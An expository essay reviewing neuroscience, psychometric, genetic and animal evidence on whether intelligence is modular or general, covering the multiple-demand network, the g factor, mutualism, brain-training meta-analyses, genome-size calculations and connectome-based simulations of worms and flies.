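Fodor and the defenders of massive modularity also use the word "module" differently. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Is the Mind a System*, says that Fodor designed his definition for systems such as vision, and that anyone who extends the idea to reasoning has to change it. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), define a module by its functional specialisation, meaning the particular job it does. By this definition, even a part of the brain that helps with every difficult task could be a module, because that would be its job. Massive modularity then becomes more plausible,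 but it no longer implies that intelligence is domain-specific.

### A network for many hard tasks

The brain does seem to have a part like that. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls it the multiple-demand network, because many different mental demands activate it. It consists of patches in the frontal and parietal lobes and a few other places.

To find it, researchers usually scan people doing an easy and a hard version of the same task. Both versions might involve looking at pictures and pressing buttons, so any extra activity in the hard one probably comes from the extra mental work. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, compared scans of 449 people on three tasks:

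- **Memory:** deciding whether a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, compared with looking out for a fixed target.
- **Reasoning:** working out whether two pairs of objects differed in the same way, compared with simple matching.
- **Arithmetic:** doing spoken sums, compared with listening to stories.

All three comparisons activated the same core of 10 areas in each hemisphere, with 17 more areas around it. Some areas responded slightly more to one task than to another.

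Averaging scans of many brains can make neighbouring areas look like a single shared one, so Assem and colleagues mapped the areas in each person separately. Overlap on a scan could still hide separate groups of cells for separate tasks, since fMRI can't pick out individual neurons. But recordings from monkeys show that many neurons in similar regions respond to combinations of a task's features, and that their responses change with the task.

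Newer work suggests that the multiple-demand network may be older than our species. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026) studied people and two macaque monkeys as they moved through an on-screen maze with their eyes. In people, choosing a route activated the network and neighbouring areas more than following a marked route did. The monkeys' brains showed a partly similar pattern, but only one monkey had clear activity in the parietal lobe, so the evidence for a matching network is tentative.

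### Damage to the shared network

A part of the brain can be active during a task without being necessary for it, but injuries can help show which parts are necessary. Duncan and others have linked the multiple-demand network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior learning. Alexandra Woolgar and others tested this link in 80 patients with brain damage and reported in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) that damage inside the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not.

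But language areas lie beside parts of the network, so some of the loss might have come from damage to the language areas. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues checked this in the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018). They used scans of healthy people to map where each system usually lies, and measured how much of each patient's damage fell within each one. They estimated the loss of fluid intelligence by comparing each patient's score on puzzles with the score expected from their age and estimated IQ before the injury. They also tested verbal fluency by asking patients to list as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, and adjusted the fluency scores for fluid intelligence.

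The table gives the correlations between damage and performance. A negative number means that patients with more damage did worse.

| Ability | Damage to the multiple-demand network | Damage to the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, compared with before the injury | −0.304 | 0.043 |
| Verbal fluency | 0.171 | −0.275 |

Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant. This is a double dissociation across a group of patients, and good evidence that problem-solving depends on brain regions outside the language areas. But the effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.304 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients, perhaps partly because they had not been tested before their injuries. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so the study can't show what happens after the most severe damage to language.

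*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a larger study, supports the idea of shared machinery but puts more emphasis on the connections within it. It examined 241 patients and measured their g factor, which captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Patients with damage to a network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the nerve fibres that connect its regions, tended to have lower scores.

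Researchers still disagree about whether fluid intelligence is one ability or several, according to *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. Fluid intelligence also doesn't explain every problem that follows damage to the frontal lobes. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports that it fully accounted for the difficulties patients with schizophrenia had on some tests of mental control, but not for their difficulties with multitasking.

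### Rewired ferrets and Braille readers

If experience alone gave each part of the brain its job, a part that received different signals should take on a different job. Researchers tested this by redirecting nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. As the ferrets grew, their auditory cortex developed a map of the angles of lines, much like the one in a normal visual cortex. The ferrets could respond to light through this pathway, but lost that ability when researchers destroyed the rewired cortex.

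Blindness seems to have a similar effect in people. When blind people read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active. In one experiment, researchers disrupted activity at the back of the brain with magnetic pulses, and blind readers made twice as many errors.

Many neuroscientists have concluded from cases like these that brain areas can take on new functions. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes monkeys that had lost all feeling in a limb. The part of the brain that had represented the limb came to respond to the face instead, across 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex.

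Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that injury or the loss of a sense strengthens existing abilities and connections rather than giving brain areas new functions. In one study of mice, a small stroke destroyed the brain area for a single whisker. Nearby cells that already responded to that whisker could become more responsive to it, but only when researchers plucked out the other whiskers and the mice had to rely on it. No new cells began to respond to it.

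Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and helped them see. But the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require a map of angles. The visual and auditory areas have similar basic circuits, so the auditory cortex may have been doing its usual kind of processing on different signals. The researchers who rewired the ferrets suggested much the same thing. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in a part of the brain with different circuits, such as the front of the frontal lobe.

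They are also sceptical about the Braille results. The magnetic pulses had a greater effect over the visual cortex than over the area that handles touch in the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. Their effects can also spread to other areas. Later studies found that most of the activity was in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. One such area responds to the sight of body parts, and also responds when blind or sighted people feel models of hands.

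Some children born with dense cataracts have had surgery as late as age 12 and could see something immediately afterwards. They were even fooled by a common visual illusion. This would be surprising if hearing and touch had taken over their visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer make a good case that brain areas are less flexible than many people think. But the idea of existing capacity is hard to test, because whenever an area does something new, one can say it had the capacity all along. Their explanation is also compatible with a good deal of generality. If similar circuits can process sight or sound, the brain may use much the same method in several domains, even though each area normally works in only one.

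### Which abilities look domain-specific

Language is the best-supported case of a domain-specific ability in people, because the evidence from injuries and scans agrees. Face recognition is another good candidate, though the responses to cars and birds make its exact domain uncertain. Arithmetic can survive the loss of language, but it strongly activates the multiple-demand network, so its independence from language doesn't mean it has its own module.

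Some higher thinking also looks specialised, which fits poorly with a simple division between modular perception and general reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a separate network that responds when people think about what others believe or want, but not when they do other demanding tasks. *Functional specialization of parallel distributed networks revealed by analysis of trial-to-trial variation* found a similar split in healthy people. Activity in one network rose with how much a question made people imagine a scene (a correlation of 0.61), but not with the question's difficulty. In a neighbouring network, activity rose with difficulty (0.70) and was unrelated to imagining scenes.

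The human mind therefore seems to combine specialised parts with shared machinery that it uses for many kinds of unfamiliar problem. This is evidence against the view that human intelligence is only a collection of domain-specific abilities, because a fixed set of such abilities would have no shared machinery.

Learning can produce some of the brain's specialised parts. Skilled readers have a brain area that responds to written words, but people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have built an area for it. Learning must have given that area its role, perhaps by using circuits that already suited the task.

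## Evidence from ability tests in people and animals

Brain injuries can impair one ability and spare another, but people who do better than average on one ability test tend to do better on nearly all the others. Someone who knows more words than average, for example, is also likely to be better than average at imagining how an object would look from another angle, though the two tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Charles Spearman described it in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since.

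### How psychologists calculate the g factor

The g factor is a single number per person that captures as much of this pattern as possible. Suppose a large group of people take ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. That is about the average for real tests, according to Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*. Put all the scores on a common scale, so that each test has a variance (a measure of how much people differ) of 1. The total variance is then 10. Next, look for the weighted average of the ten scores that accounts for the largest share of this total. Since all the correlations are equal, the best choice gives every test the same weight, and its share is

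(1 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 37%

The 1 is a test's own variance, and each of the other nine tests adds 0.3. The share would be 10% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they correlated perfectly.

The remaining 63% reflects specific abilities, luck and measurement error. So g leaves plenty of room for individual strengths and weaknesses. Someone who beats 84% of people on one of these tests should expect to beat only about 62% on another. Real tests also form clusters. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. Most psychologists therefore put a layer of broad abilities between g and the individual tests.

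The 37% is slightly too high, because this method (principal component analysis) includes some variance specific to single tests. A stricter method that counts only the variance the tests share would give 30% here. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used both methods on the same seven tests and got 35.8% and 26.5%. They put the usual range at about 25% to 50%.

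Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that if every correlation in a set of ability tests is positive, it must mathematically have a general factor, g. Finding g therefore adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive, and it leaves open why they are. Kovacs and Conway (2019) call g an "illusion of explanation" when people treat it as the cause of the correlations.

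### Three ways to get a g factor

The simplest answer is that people use one general ability for every test, and some people have more of it. But Arthur Jensen, one of the leading defenders of g, denied that it was a mental process. He thought it reflected a property that many separate processes share, such as speed. Similarly, the machines in a workshop would all slow down if the voltage dropped, even if they shared only a power supply. On Jensen's view, a mind could have a strong g factor and still consist of modules. The condition of the brain's long-distance wiring is a promising candidate for this shared property, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

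In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a g factor can appear even if nothing is common to every test. Suppose a score on any test is the sum of ten small mental processes, which vary independently from person to person. Two tests with three processes in common will then correlate at 0.3. Twenty-eight processes can be distributed among ten tests so that every pair of tests shares exactly three, although no process contributes to more than four tests. The correlations are the same as in the first example, so g again accounts for 37% of the variance.

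Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a modern version of this idea. They propose that a typical test item requires some processes specific to words, numbers or shapes, and some executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Many different tests require the executive processes, so scores on them correlate, but no single process is necessary for every item. The executive processes are also bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. In a simplified example, a puzzle requires someone to remember the rules, ignore distractions and picture shapes. If they have a 90% chance of managing each, they will solve it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. If their chance of ignoring distractions is only 30%, this falls to 24%, and even a perfect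 memory and imagination would raise it only to 30%. The same weakness will also lower their scores on verbal tests.

The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. They suggested that abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. A child who reasons well can work out what new words mean, and a child who knows more words can follow more complicated arguments. In their model, each ability *x*ᵢ grows at the rate

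d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ sets how fast the ability grows, *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

If the unaided levels of two abilities vary equally and are uncorrelated, and *M* is 0.15 in both directions, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.15 ÷ (1 + 0.15²), or about 0.29. A little mutual help can therefore produce a typical correlation.

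### Evidence that separates the explanations

A single round of testing can't show whether a general ability or Thomson's overlapping processes produce the correlations between test scores, because statisticians have proved that both can fit the same correlations equally well. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a way to distinguish Thomson's model from mutualism in principle. Its account of Thomson's model implies that the correlations would vanish if each test measured only one ability, whereas under mutualism they would remain because the abilities themselves would be related. However, nobody seems able to make tests that measure only one ability.

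Changes over time are more useful. IQ scores rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on Raven's matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If people used one general ability, g, for all these tests, it is hard to see why the gains would be so uneven. Some defenders of g reply that the Flynn effect involves only specific abilities. Kovacs and Conway think the same reply would be less convincing for brain injuries that damage one ability and spare another, because it would leave so little for g to do.

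Mutualism makes the distinctive prediction that people who are ahead in one ability will later improve faster in others. Kievit and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), with 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the results better than either a single g factor or investment theory, which holds that people use reasoning to acquire knowledge but doesn't predict that knowledge improves reasoning. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019).

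These results are good evidence that abilities help one another to develop, but people weren't randomly assigned larger vocabularies, so some unmeasured advantage could have driven both kinds of gain. The results also don't show that mutualism produces all of g. Process overlap could create some of the correlation between abilities, and mutualism could amplify it. The best support for process overlap is that working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, correlates very strongly with g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives an average correlation of 0.72. The multiple-demand network could plausibly carry out such widely used processes.

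Researchers dispute how far this theory departs from the older view. One reply to Kovacs and Conway is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). A few processes that most difficult tasks require would be general in the everyday sense, even if none of them is universal.

### Genes shared across abilities

Specific abilities are about as heritable as g. *Multi-polygenic score prediction of mathematics, reading, and language abilities* gives average heritabilities of 56% for specific abilities and 50% for g, meaning that genetic differences account for about half of the variation between people in the groups studied. A genetic correlation between two tests measures how far the DNA differences that go with higher scores on one also go with higher scores on the other. Procopio and colleagues report that genetic correlations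 between cognitive tests are typically above 0.6, about twice as high as the correlations between the scores.

De la Fuente and colleagues extracted a genetic g factor from seven tests, the largest of which had 331,679 participants. On average, it accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in a test, but it accounted for 95% in a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order and only 9% in reaction time. When Procopio and colleagues added five tests of reading and language, the average fell to 47%. So roughly half of the genetic influence on a typical test is shared with the other tests.

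A model with a single genetic factor may also be too simple. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* reports that a one-factor model fitted twelve cognitive measures poorly, scoring 0.71 on a fit index with a maximum of 1, while a model with three correlated factors scored 0.96.

The genetic evidence makes it unlikely that the positive manifold is merely a product of schooling or of how people take tests, but it doesn't show the mechanism. A gene associated with higher scores on many tests might improve a general ability, make neurons everywhere a little faster, or strengthen one process that many tests require. Under mutualism, it might improve only vocabulary, which would then help the other abilities develop.

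### Williams syndrome and savants

Some people's abilities are far more uneven than we would expect from g. Williams syndrome is a rare condition in which a couple of dozen genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7. Most people with it have an intellectual disability and great difficulty with spatial tasks, such as copying a simple pattern with blocks, yet many speak fluently and have a good vocabulary. In 1994, Paul Wang and Ursula Bellugi found that people with Williams syndrome were better than people with Down syndrome at repeating a list of digits, but worse at repeating a sequence of taps on blocks. Kovacs and Conway regard dissociations like this as strong evidence against a single general ability.

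People with Williams syndrome usually have good language compared with their other abilities, not compared with other people of the same age. The adult pattern also isn't present from the start. Sarah Paterson and her colleagues reported in 1999 that infants with Williams syndrome were as slow to learn words as infants with Down syndrome, although adults with Williams syndrome have much better language than adults with Down syndrome. The infants with Williams syndrome did better with numbers than those with Down syndrome, but the adults with Williams syndrome did worse than the adults with Down syndrome. The syndrome shows that language and spatial ability can develop to very different levels, but it doesn't show that the genes built one module and left out another.

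Savants have a remarkable skill despite a disability that limits most of their other abilities. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied Christopher, a savant who couldn't live independently but could read and translate about 15 to 20 languages. Other savants can name the day of the week for almost any date, or play a piece of music after hearing it once. These cases show that someone can reach an extraordinary level in one domain without high general ability. But savants are rare, and many practise their skill obsessively, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from a special mechanism and how much from thousands of hours of learning.

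### Chess masters and brain training

The abilities of experts without any disability are also narrow. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. So masters have a huge store of chess patterns rather than an exceptional memory for everything.

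Practising something demanding might still improve general ability. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which learning algebra helps with geometry, from far transfer, in which learning algebra helps with Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined the results of 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. They found near transfer, but the far-transfer results depended on what the comparison group did. Some studies had a passive control group, whose members carried on as usual, and others had an active one, whose members did some other activity. People who believe they are doing brain training may try harder on the final test, and an active group helps cancel out this effect.

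The table gives far-transfer effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.12 is about two IQ points. The first column of figures combines studies with active and passive control groups. The second uses only active groups and corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

| Training | Active and passive groups | Active groups only, corrected |
|---|---|---|
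| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The chess figure for active control groups comes from only three samples, but there is considerable other evidence. Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between studies with active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's team counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. The uncorrected effects are small even if Au's team is right about control groups.

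This is strong evidence that what people learn from such training stays close to what they practised. It is weaker evidence that the mechanisms they learn with are specialised, since a general learning mechanism can produce narrow skills. The results are a problem for a simple form of mutualism, which implies that a gain in working memory should spread to other abilities. Its defenders could answer that a few weeks of practice teach people tricks for the training task without improving working memory, or that abilities take years to strengthen one another.

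### General ability in animals

If general ability required language or schooling, other animals wouldn't have a g factor. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies that looked for one, and the best evidence comes from mice. In most studies, mice that did well at one kind of learning, such as finding their way through a maze, also tended to do well at others, such as telling smells apart. A single factor usually accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in scores. Researchers also measured the mice's senses, running speed and fear, and these didn't fully explain the pattern. Mice with high scores were also better at ignoring distracting information and at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the alternatives.

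These percentages are similar to the human ones, but they can mislead because they depend partly on the number of tests. With five tests, the first factor must account for at least 20% of the variance, even if the tests are unrelated. It reaches 38% if the average correlation between the five tests is only about 0.22, whereas with ten tests an average of 0.33 is needed to reach 40%. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) avoids this problem by analysing the correlations directly. The average of 555 correlations was 0.185, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.29, which the paper describes as relatively weak support for general intelligence.

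Results for our closest relatives conflict. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees found no g factor, but it found none in 105 human two-year-olds either, so the tests may have been unsuitable for detecting one. A later study of 99 chimpanzees, using most of the same tasks, found a g factor that was about 53% heritable, though one standard way of presenting the factors made g seem absent from the same data. Two studies that combined several species of apes or monkeys found no general factor, but they had few animals from each species.

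Comparisons between species show a clearer pattern. Among 62 primate species, those in which researchers had recorded more innovation also tended to have more tool use, social learning and deception. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Burkart and colleagues think it unlikely that this is just because species with more of one specialised module also have more of the others. One of their reasons is that species that score higher on this kind of general factor also show more self-control in separate experiments.

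Critics question what these factors mean. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that different sets of tasks can give different estimates of g. It adds that many animal tests may depend on associative learning, such as connecting a colour with food, which could create correlations without a general ability. (Learning that works for colours, smells and places is fairly general, though far from reasoning.) *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but describes it as "presently only a statistical construct". *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that Burkart and colleagues confuse a pattern in test scores with how animals think.

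Burkart and colleagues point out that the lack of a g factor wouldn't prove that a mind consists of inborn modules. Animals can use a general ability to learn a skill and then practise it until it is fast and automatic, much like an inborn module. Only chimpanzees that grow up among tool users come to see a stick as a possible tool. If each animal used its general ability to master a different skill, scores on different tests might not correlate.

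### Differences between people and the structure of one mind

The g factor depends on differences between people. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody to compare them with. If everyone had an equally good general mechanism for learning, it would contribute nothing to the correlations between test scores, however much each person relied on it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* similarly argues that the g factor describes a population, not how general any one member is, and that this would also apply to a population of AI models.

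Patterns between people can reverse within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because they have had more practice, but any typist who speeds up will make more. To test whether mental abilities also behave differently within a person, researchers gave 101 young adults the same nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. According to *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, the g factor was much less prominent in each person's day-to-day changes than in the differences between people, and the pattern of those changes varied from one person to another. This doesn't rule out a general mechanism, since one that worked equally well every day wouldn't show up in daily changes, but it does mean that we can't infer the structure of a mind from the g factor.

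Working memory accounted for the largest share of the common variation both within people and between them. This fits the evidence from brain scans and injuries that shared machinery works alongside specialised parts. Specialised abilities can develop to very different levels, and much of what people learn is useful only in the domain where they learned it.

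## Evidence from brain anatomy and the genome

People seem to have some shared mental machinery alongside specialised parts, but either could be simple or complicated. The brain's complex anatomy doesn't by itself show that intelligence has no simple principles, because a complicated mechanism can have a simple job. For example, a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose only job is to signal that its body has stretched, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. The neuron fires more as the body stretches further.

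### A compact theory or a heap of tricks

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, call this question the "intelligibility of intelligence". They ask how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, rather than being a collection of solutions to special cases. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, favoured the physics-like view, saying that reaching the human level could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays" and then about a third of a Manhattan Project. Cosmides and Tooby, who compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, favoured the special-case view.

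If McCarthy was right, human-level AI could arrive suddenly, and people might understand it well enough to make it safe. If intelligence is instead a large collection of special-purpose methods, progress should be more gradual and the resulting machines harder to understand.

Salamon and colleagues found evidence for both views. In theory, a program of under 100 lines can learn to predict any computable source of data as well as any other program. But it needs unlimited data and computing power, so it doesn't show that a practical learner can be that simple.

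Evolution gives more practical evidence. If intelligence has simple principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the same brain tissue, much as engineers can speed up some computers by adding more of the same circuits. If intelligence is a large collection of tricks, no simple change should help much. Salamon and colleagues compare the second case to a phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the thousands of numbers in the second. Larger brains tend to go with greater intelligence, and complex learning evolved separately in octopuses, crows and elephants. Salamon and colleagues count both facts as evidence for simple principles.

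On the other hand, people are very good at seeing and finding their way but struggle to do long sums in their heads. This suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking, and that people adapt these abilities to new problems, for example by picturing an abstract idea. The evidence from the history of human culture is mixed too. The scientific method is a simple idea that helped with almost everything, but societies also became more capable through specific solutions such as potato farming and Arabic numerals.

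Overall, Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles. Since 2010, AI developers have made great progress by training similar kinds of network on more data with more computing power. This strengthens the case for a fairly simple recipe, though not for a simple theory of why it works.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of the companion to their book. More or less the same genes that let people chip stone axes also let them invent nuclear reactors. If each task needed its own principles, people would have had to evolve a brain area for nuclear reactors before they could invent them. They didn't, which is good evidence that human intelligence relies on some widely useful pattern, though the pattern might still take a long time to describe.

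Yudkowsky and Soares think people could come to understand intelligence even if ChatGPT remained hard to understand after decades of study. People understand fire, for example, even though they can't predict which fragment of a burning log will be the first ember to float away.

### Brain size and IQ

Salamon and colleagues relied partly on a 2005 meta-analysis, which put the correlation between brain volume and IQ at 0.33. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they analysed the data in many other reasonable ways, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the mid-0.20s. Some of the correlation may come from selective reporting, since early studies found larger effects than later ones.

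With a correlation of 0.24, brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Someone whose brain is larger than 84% of other people's has an expected IQ about 3.6 points above average. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a similar correlation of 0.276, from a single study of 18,426 people in Britain. It also points out that men and women differ substantially in brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, so how a brain is organised must matter as well.

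The newer figure makes this evidence for simple principles weaker than it looked in 2010. People with larger brains do tend to have slightly higher IQ scores, as we would expect if more of the same tissue helps. But a mind made of special tricks might also benefit from room for more of them, and good health in childhood could increase both brain size and IQ.

### The genome calculation

The genome gives a better idea of how long the recipe for a brain can be. It consists of about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms. Two bits are enough to distinguish four possibilities, so the genome can hold at most

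3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Suppose the genes contained a list of the neuron that each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so the list would need

100 trillion × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits ≈ 450 terabytes

That is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. A more efficient list would still be far too large to fit in the genome. If each neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, 17 bits per synapse would be enough, but the list would still take about 210 terabytes. The genome also has to help build the rest of the body.

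So the genes must provide rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections in response to experience, rather than a list of those connections. One rule, such as "cells of this type grow towards that chemical", can guide millions of connections. The brain's wiring can therefore be very complicated even if the genetic instructions are much shorter than a full description of it.

But 775 megabytes is enough for the text of more than a thousand novels, whereas the basic equations of electromagnetism fit in a few lines. The calculation rules out a full list of connections, but it doesn't show that the rules are simple, because a recipe of that length could contain a great many special tricks.

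### Why a genome is not a blueprint

A common objection to calculations like this is that the genome isn't a blueprint. A blueprint shows where each part of a building goes, whereas a gene usually specifies a protein or helps to control other genes, and its effects depend on the cell around it. DNA also needs a living cell to read it, and a human embryo needs its mother's body. The genome's 775 megabytes therefore leave out some of what is needed to build a human.

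This is correct, so the size of the genome doesn't strictly limit the length of the whole recipe. But that is no reason to think the wiring is written down somewhere else, and nobody has found a list of future synapses in an egg cell either. The detail of the wiring has to come from growth, chance and experience.

Similarly, the code used to train an AI is much smaller than the network it produces. A programmer can write a small language model and its training procedure in a few hundred lines, or roughly 25 kilobytes of text. A network with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, 8 million times as much. Training a network that large takes more code, because developers must divide the work among thousands of chips, but the code is still tiny compared with the weights.

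The objection about the genome applies here too. The training code needs a computer to run it and usually relies on libraries that other people wrote. Much of what ends up in the weights comes from the training data, which can run to trillions of words. The comparison shows that a short set of rules can produce a very complicated network if the network has enough to learn from.

### The worm that nobody can simulate

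A complete map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, would be enough to understand the brain if the wiring explained how it works. Neuroscientists have made complete connectomes only for small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system (1986) |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | A female brain (2024) and a male brain and nerve cord (2026) |
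| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small samples |

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the cost of mapping a brain was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost about $86 billion.

Attempts to simulate a worm show how little a map of its neurons may explain. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a 2025 blog post by a researcher who studied worms, lists four projects since the late 1990s that tried and failed to do so. It also describes a 2024 model from Beijing that covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. The simulated worm can only zigzag forwards, and it can't learn.

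This is difficult partly because neurons don't communicate only through the connections on the map. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate a worm's neurons and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals didn't spread as models based on anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they share no synapse with.

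Models of parts of the worm have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Without any outside signal, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement, which matches another study's finding about the worm's network.

The failures to simulate the worm are a reason to doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain soon, but they are little evidence about whether intelligence has simple principles. A simulation has to reproduce all the worm's peculiarities, including many that have nothing to do with intelligence, so someone could understand how learning works in general and still not know why a particular worm turns left.

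### Models of the fly brain

Wiring has turned out to be more informative in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 of its neurons with a few simple rules:

1. Each neuron has a voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts.
2. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to. The size of the change depends on the number of synapses between them, and the direction depends on the chemical the neuron releases.
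3. The voltage then drifts back towards its resting level.
4. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and goes back to −52.

The rules are the same for every neuron. The researchers took almost all the numbers from the map or from earlier studies and adjusted only one, the strength of a single synapse.

Activating the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons sent a signal to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This result depended on the details of the map, since the signal reached the motor neuron in every simulation with the real wiring but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths.

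The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from extending its proboscis towards strong sugar. This was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from an experiment in which most types of neuron had no effect. The researchers activated each type in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model got 101 of the 106 right, but always guessing "no movement" would have got 92. Its positive predictions are more impressive. It predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Excluding this experiment,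 84% of its predictions were right.

Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, so inhibitory neurons often have nothing to inhibit. The model therefore missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also underestimated the effect of a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on slower chemical signals that the model leaves out.

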